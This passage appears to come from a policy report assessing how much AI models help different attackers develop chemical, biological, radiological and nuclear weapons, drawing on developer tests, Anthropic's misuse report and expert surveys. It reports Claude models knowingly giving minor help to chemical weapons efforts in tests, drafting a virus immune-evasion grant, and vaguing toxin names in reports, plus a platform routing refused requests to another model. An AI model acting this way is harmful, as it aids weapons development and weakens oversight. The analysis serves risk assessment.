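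The two statements about Mythos 5 are consistent because CB-2 covers only whether a model can replace a rare specialist in developing a new weapon. A model could double the speed of a team that already has such a specialist and still fall below the threshold. CB-2 therefore doesn't measure how much AI speeds up a capable group or a state. That speedup could matter a great deal to governments trying to detect a weapons programme.

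Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September. In a summary of its tests, Anthropic (2026) reports that the model struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on papers' abstracts. Users without expertise in the area also missed some of its scientific errors. Anthropic treats the model as meeting CB-1 and restricts its help with biology research that someone could misuse.

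These weaknesses are easy to miss in short tests. In one automated test, people and models predicted a property of genetic sequences and designed new ones. On average, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and better than three-quarters of the 57 skilled people who had taken the test. Anthropic then gave both models 24 hours to run a harmless protein design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs requested. Opus 5 made two attempts, delivering 17 unranked designs in one and nothing in the other. Three runs are too few for a firm comparison, but they show that similar test scores don't guarantee similar performance on a long project.

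Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but objected that Anthropic's conclusion rests on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts. They also objected that Anthropic had published no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks, though METR had examined the model's ability to automate AI research. They suspected that the model might have scored higher on the genetic sequence test with more computing power.

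The objection about experts seems right, particularly for chemistry, where one different opinion could change the conclusion. An independent review would help most here because the evidence is largely judgement and outsiders can't repeat the tests.

### Whether biology tests can stand in for chemistry

OpenAI says in its framework that it will use biology tests as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. Similarly, Anthropic's automated tests of Opus 5 all concerned biology. Anthropic says it first focused its tests and safeguards on biological weapons because of the potential consequences.

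Developers can use biology scores to decide when to apply safeguards against both biological and chemical weapons, without testing chemistry separately. This can work because a model that is good at one science is often good at another, but it fails if a model is more helpful with chemical weapons than its biology scores suggest.

The Mythos 5.1 ratings are weak evidence that this could happen. Two of the three chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, a 3 on Anthropic's scale, and the third gave it a 0. The biologists' median was 2. Three chemists are too few to settle the question, but their disagreement is a good reason to ask more.

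The obstacles also differ, so a virology test can't show whether a model would help someone replace a controlled precursor or solve the production problems that defeated Aum. A knowledge test also can't show whether a model is willing to help. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that in some tests where models operated a computer, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave chemical weapons efforts some help, which Anthropic described as minor. Even so, chemistry needs its own tests of both knowledge and willingness.

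### Nuclear tests with governments

A developer can't easily test for nuclear risks on its own, because its staff may not be allowed to know which answers are dangerous. OpenAI's framework says the company would strengthen its safeguards, in consultation with the US government, if a model could meaningfully help with nuclear or radiological threats.

Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, to assess whether Anthropic's models could contribute to nuclear proliferation. In 2025 they announced a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and reported 96% accuracy in early tests.

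That figure describes how well the filter sorts conversations. It doesn't show how much a model could help someone build a weapon, or whether a state would gain more than a terrorist group. Governments have good reasons to keep such results secret, since a list of a model's most useful answers would help people trying to build weapons, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the conclusions.

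The secrecy of nuclear evaluation results probably matters less for non-state groups, which would still lack fissile material however well a model answered. It could be important for states with nuclear engineers. Radiological weapons are different because much of the relevant science is public and Amazon has already tested written plans.

### Five biological cases

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report describes five biological cases, all involving working scientists. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of its products' potential misuse for biological weapons.

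| Users | Work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists seeking a state grant | Making a virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Claude's filters blocked the requests |
| A researcher | Planning to adapt an animal virus to mammals | Filters confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Customers of an unauthorised reseller | A grant application on helping a virus evade immunity | Claude Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour |
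| A state-supported researcher | Software to design molecules based on natural venoms | The researcher built it |
| A researcher in a national programme | Redesigning toxins on a computer | The researcher asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in reports |

Anthropic doesn't claim that anyone in these cases meant harm. The same research could lead to vaccines or medicines, and nothing published about the cases shows that anyone made or released a weapon. The company had other reasons for concern, such as the plan to carry out the first project at a military institute.

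A scientist with good intentions may still contribute to a weapons project. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of people who believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A state could similarly divide a weapons project into parts that look innocent to both the researchers and the AI.

All five cases involve trained individuals, small groups or state-backed research, and none involves an untrained person. The toxin cases also fall partly under chemical weapons. The cases fit the view that trained people can make more use of AI in biology, but they don't measure uplift. For example, a chatbot that helps a virologist draft a grant application in an hour saves time, but the virologist could have written it without the chatbot, and the draft doesn't make them able to do the experiments.

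Safeguards had mixed success. In the first case, the operator of the platform that connected the virologists to Claude started sending refused requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the operator's accounts, but the operator returned within days. One developer's filters can slow down a determined user without stopping them, particularly if another company's model will answer.

The cases also help explain why Anthropic has broadened its safeguards. Its filters for 2025 models were mainly meant to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons. It now restricts a much wider range of biology research on its strongest models because it can no longer rule out that they would help skilled users do dangerous work.

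### Conventional weapons as a comparison

Anthropic found more direct weapons work outside the CBRN types. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports six cases involving conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni case apparently concerned the Houthis, an armed group that controls territory.

In one of the Russian cases, a small freelance team used Claude to write software for armed drones that could choose targets and detonate without a person's approval. The team was testing its code on real hardware. Drone parts are sold to the public and much of the remaining work is programming, so an AI model can help with a larger share of the project than it could with a nerve agent. This fits the argument from scarce inputs, although the team already had relevant skills.

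Another Russian case is more relevant to CBRN weapons. A man who described himself as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries for goods that European export controls prevented him from buying directly. Claude also drafted emails that hid who the goods were for. Anthropic says such use is hard to detect because each request looks like ordinary business.

The case shows that AI can help people obtain material as well as technical knowledge. If it helped someone obtain chemical precursors, it would raise R in the product model. But the goods in this case were not precursors, and the buyer was a professional who probably knew the trade already. An untrained individual with no company or suppliers might get much less from the same advice.

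Individuals have used chatbots before attacks with conventional explosives. Las Vegas police said the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel on New Year's Day 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. In a court filing about the May 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, the FBI said the bomber had used an AI chat program to research explosives.

Neither case establishes uplift. The Las Vegas attacker had served in the US Army's special forces, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him only public information. Both men might have found what they needed with a search engine. The cases show that some people planning violence will ask a chatbot for technical help, so the absence of a similar CBRN attack can't be because attackers never think to ask one.

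### Why the public record is incomplete

A developer can see only what people do with its own products, and sometimes it can't see that either. The virologists' platform, for example, used a service that didn't store the content of conversations. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without any company monitoring them. Police may find conversations with the model on a seized computer, but they first need a reason to seize it.

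Filters can also miss whole groups of users. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. Counts of blocked requests from that period would leave those conversations out, though the gap isn't evidence that any contractor misused a model.

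The people a developer catches are also a biased sample. Someone who openly asks for a weapon is easy to spot, while a scientist can present the same work as medical research. Anthropic's five biological cases all involved attempts to get around its ban on users in certain countries, which gave it an extra reason to investigate. A scientist doing similar work in a permitted country might attract less attention.

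Developers also choose which detected cases to publish. Suppose 100 beginners and ten scientists misuse a model, and the developer detects 60 of the beginners and two of the scientists. If it publishes only the most unusual cases, readers might hear about the two scientists and none of the beginners. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, so the lack of beginners among them is weak evidence that beginners are not trying.

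Failed attempts leave even less evidence. A person who gets poor advice, ruins an experiment and gives up has no reason to tell anyone, and a developer may never learn whether its model helped or misled them. This makes it impossible to calculate a success rate from published cases. Anthropic also withholds the names of the scientists, institutions and countries, which protects people who may be innocent but prevents outsiders from checking its account.

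State use is probably the hardest to detect. In one of the Chinese cases, a defence researcher who was building targeting software with Claude also ran a separate model on an internal network. A government could put all its sensitive questions to a model like that, and no outside developer would have a record of them.

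## What expert surveys and reviews say about who gains

No published trial seems to have measured what AI adds to an organised group or a state, so the evidence about them is mostly expert opinion. Experts broadly agree that AI gives more practical help to people with relevant training than to beginners. They disagree about whether states or moderately skilled attackers gain most, and about which attackers deserve the most attention.

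### A survey on three weapon types

Bajema and Zarka asked experts about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but not radiological ones. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, paid for the study, which is dated September 2025 and came out in January 2026.

The researchers reviewed the literature and conducted interviews, then wrote a survey of about 150 questions. Experts answered only the parts that matched their knowledge, rating statements on a scale and adding comments. A workshop of people from government, universities and industry then discussed the results and looked five to ten years ahead. The findings about who gains most come from the experts the team brought together rather than from the survey ratings.

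| Weapon | Survey respondents per core question | Who gains most from AI | What still limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 20 to 42 | States developing a weapon, more than established nuclear powers | Fissile material and secret design data |
| Biological | 29 to 53 | Scientists who lack weapons knowledge, and states designing new agents | Laboratory skill and the unpredictability of living things |
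| Chemical | 17 to 34 | People with some chemistry background, and those evading export controls | Safe handling and large-scale production |

The experts' answer for biological weapons fits someone like Aum's chief biologist. The table leaves out non-state groups interested in nuclear weapons. The experts expected AI to help these groups mainly with reconnaissance, such as identifying key staff or weaknesses in a site's security. That could help a group plan a theft of fissile material, but the group would still have to carry out the theft.

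### "An accelerator, not an equaliser"

Bajema and Zarka summarise the survey by calling AI "an accelerator, not an equaliser". They mean that it speeds up people who can already do much of the work but doesn't bring beginners up to their level. Beginners gain little from completing the first part of a project sooner if they can't finish the rest.

The phrase fits beginners better than people with intermediate expertise. If AI teaches a biologist what they don't know about weapons, it narrows the gap between them and a weapons specialist, which is a kind of equalising.

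The study's main text and appendix also differ on who gains most. In the main text, the experts interviewed say it is states with strong technical staff and plenty of resources. In the appendix, mid-level attackers gain most for biological and chemical weapons. Both could be true if the experts had different kinds of gain in mind, since a biologist might acquire a new ability while a state saves time on a much larger programme.

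States also have trouble using AI well. People who build AI systems and people who understand weapons rarely work on the same team, and Bajema and Zarka expect bureaucracy and rivalry between departments to slow projects that need both. Small groups have fewer departments to coordinate but also far fewer specialists.

The workshop's experts saw operational planning and disinformation as the most immediate risks for all three weapon types. A shortage of material usually limits attackers, but someone can spread a false report of a chemical attack without having any chemicals. The experts thought such deception could have more effect than a real chemical attack. An untrained individual could therefore use AI to cause panic without obtaining a weapon.

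### How reliable the survey is

The samples are small. If 12 of 17 chemical experts agreed with a statement, the true level of agreement among all such experts could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 90%, even if the 17 were a random sample. Bajema and Zarka also report most results in words such as "most" or "strong consensus", without percentages, so readers can't tell a narrow majority from near-unanimity.

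Most of the experts came from the United States and allied countries. The researchers deliberately favoured people who advise or support governments, because much of the published literature is speculative and there are few real cases to study. Government advisers may know about cases that outsiders don't. But they may also have read the same assessments and attended the same briefings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views independently.

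Nobody has tested the judgements either, and a past forecast shows how hard that can be. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey for US senator Richard Lugar in which experts put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50%. Insurgents in Iraq used a toxic industrial gas during that period, so whether the forecast came true depends on what counts as an attack. A statement that AI "most benefits" one kind of attacker is even harder to check unless the experts say what they would expect to see if it were true.

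The fieldwork also predates the more capable models of 2026, so the size of the gains that experts described in 2025 is probably out of date. The experts' ranking may have held up better, because it depends mostly on equipment, skill and access, which new models have changed less. Bajema and Zarka recommend testing many models often to measure uplift.

### From a test result to a number of attacks

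Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), developed a framework for estimating deaths from epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. The estimate is based on a test result, such as how many more graduates can make a virus when they have AI assistance.

He multiplies six quantities. The first three are the number of people with a given education and enough money, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, and the share who could also manage the work outside the laboratory, such as avoiding the police. The other three are the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

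The table uses Righetti's estimates to compare how many attempts each group would make in a year. It multiplies the number in each group able to make a virus by the yearly chance that each of them would try. It leaves out the chance that the police stop them or that the virus fails to spread.

| Education | Able to make a virus, before and after AI crosses his thresholds | Expected attempts per year, before and after |
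|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 30,000 to 60,000 | 0.009 to 0.018 |
| Bachelor's degree in any STEM subject | 200,000 to 2.2 million | 0.006 to 0.132 |
| Everyone else | 200,000 to 2 million | 0.002 to 0.040 |

The share of attempts made by biologists with doctorates falls from about half to a tenth, while the share made by bachelor's graduates rises from a third to more than two-thirds. Many of those graduates studied subjects such as engineering or computing, so they count as untrained in biology. These figures are compatible with the view that trained people gain most. Engineers as a group can account for more of the added risk because there are so many of them, even if a biologist gains more than an engineer.

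The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI raises the share of graduates who can make a virus from 1% to 11%. Righetti also assumes that graduates become twice as likely to try. If the share rose only to 3% and graduates were no more likely to try, they would make about 0.018 attempts a year, the same as the biologists.

The eight-week laboratory trial is the closest test of that assumption so far. So few people completed all three core tasks that the true effect of AI could plausibly be anything from a loss of ten percentage points to a gain of seven. A ten-point gain from mid-2025 models therefore looks unlikely, though newer models might do better. The result is too imprecise to distinguish a two-point gain from no gain.

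From past plots, surveys and other evidence, Righetti estimates that about half of the people attempting a project give up each time its length doubles. Of those who put in at least a month, about 16% would continue for six months and 8% for a year. If AI cut a year's work to six months, twice as many people might last long enough to finish. Help that only saves a patient attacker time can therefore let an impatient one succeed.

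Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, reviewed Righetti's analysis and made their own estimates. Their median estimate was that the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, while Righetti estimated a rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The estimates are fairly close, but his may have influenced theirs.

Righetti rates the evidence as strong for the number of people and the deaths an epidemic might cause, but weak for laboratory success, how many people would try, and whether a release would spread. He consulted people on both sides of the dispute over tacit knowledge, including Ouagrham-Gormley and Brent. The framework can show how much their disagreement matters but not which side is right.

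### Groups, insiders and states

Righetti deliberately left out larger groups and states. In a September 2026 review, Chan and colleagues consider them separately, but only for biology. They expect lone attackers to gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while a lack of expertise and practical skill still holds them back. Organised groups can do more with the same information because they can pool skills and equipment.

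Chan and colleagues expect states to gain less relative to what they can already do. But a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialists, private data and automated laboratories. The same difference between relative and absolute gains could explain Bajema and Zarka's two answers. Chan and colleagues base this view on reasoning, however, because the trials they review did not compare states with other attackers.

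Experts disagree more clearly about organised groups. Bajema and Zarka put non-state actors and less capable states in one category and say AI mostly helps them find and understand information. That category covers both a lone beginner and a group like Aum. Chan and colleagues' separate category for organised groups seems more useful, since Aum could have tested a chatbot's suggestions in its own laboratories.

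Chan and colleagues also treat insiders as a distinct risk, because insiders can get around identity checks, authorisation and monitoring. Safeguards built into a model do less to stop them. This supports the concern about insiders at biological laboratories, but neither the review nor the survey covers people who work with radioactive sources. The view that those insiders gain the most from AI assistance with radiological weapons therefore rests on the argument about access.

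*Converging Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) report that drew on workshops with more than 300 people, calls AI a "capability multiplier" for many kinds of attacker. It treats major military powers as central because they have the money and institutions to use AI fully, but it also finds that barriers are falling for non-state groups. Consistent with the argument from scarce inputs, FAS thinks AI may not currently help anyone build a radiological or nuclear weapon, but could help them choose targets, plan delivery and predict the effects.

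Brent and McKelvey are the main dissenters about beginners. They think that models already available in 2025 increased the risk of biological weapons. They want tests of whether a model can guide someone through each essential part of the work. Developers could use the results to train models more safely, but Brent and McKelvey warn that better tests may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. If they are right about tacit knowledge, lone beginners should rank much higher than most of the other experts place them.

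Other specialists regard much of this as unsettled. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, set out a research agenda for RAND after five workshops with experts in AI safety and in deterring CBRN attacks. They expect AI to help defenders detect and respond to threats, but also to help both states and non-state actors develop more sophisticated weapons. They want more research on questions that studies of one person with a chatbot hardly address: how these effects interact and what they mean for deterrence and crises, particularly between the United States and China.

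### Whether lone attackers with viruses get too much attention

In their TIME essay *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that AI safety work focuses too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and so gives too little scrutiny to states, terrorist groups, chemical weapons and improvised explosives.

Their essay opens with a 2023 demonstration in which Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, took test tubes to a White House briefing. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if someone assembled them correctly, and he said a chatbot had given him the recipe. The demonstration got officials' attention, but because Casagrande was an expert, it was better evidence of what a trained person could do with a chatbot than of what a beginner could.

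Hersman and Nelson are right that chemical weapons need their own tests. Since their essay appeared in February 2026, developers have done somewhat more of this testing, but neither Amazon's four-weapon trial nor Anthropic's chemistry ratings measured how much AI helps a trained chemist.

They also argue that someone who explores a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one, so ignoring smaller threats could mean missing an early warning. This is possible, but Aum did the reverse and turned to chemical weapons after its biological attacks failed. The better reason to watch for chemical plots is that they are more common and can themselves kill people.

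The scale of harm is one of two main arguments for concentrating on lone attackers with viruses. Righetti estimates that a successful epidemic attack would kill about 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. In his scenario, AI adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, while the attacks in the POICN database caused about 16 known deaths a year. Even if his estimate were a hundred times too high, the added deaths would still be several times the historical average.

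That comparison is between a forecast and a record of past attacks that excludes those by governments, including Syria's. It supports paying more attention to epidemics than to non-state chemical attacks, but it is a much weaker reason to neglect states, because a state could also release a contagious disease, probably with a better chance of success.

The other argument is that AI could newly enable far more people at the lower end of ability. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able today, so AI has the most room to change what they can do. In his scenario, the number of people who could engineer a virus rises from about 89,000 to 981,000. No government could watch that many people as closely as intelligence agencies already watch the small number of states. But this argument depends on AI overcoming the laboratory barrier for large numbers of people, which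 existing trials have not shown.

Bajema and Zarka complain, much as Hersman and Nelson do, that the focus on AI and biology draws attention away from nuclear and chemical risks. Righetti says that state programmes and well-resourced groups need their own analysis, and that his estimate is better seen as a lower bound on total biological risk.

Which attackers deserve the most attention depends partly on whether a developer or a government is setting the priorities. An AI company can do the most about people who rely on its public models, many of whom act alone, and much less about a state that builds its own system. Developers therefore have a good reason to give lone attackers more attention, but governments would be wrong to copy that priority.

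Hersman and Nelson want governments and companies to work together, because governments have secret intelligence about attackers, while companies know their models and can see suspicious use. They propose joint teams whose members have clearance to see both kinds of information. Such teams would need strict limits on access to private conversations, most of which have nothing to do with weapons. Anthropic's nuclear work with the National Nuclear Security Administration and the biology pilot at Los Alamos are small precedents, but neither covers chemical weapons.
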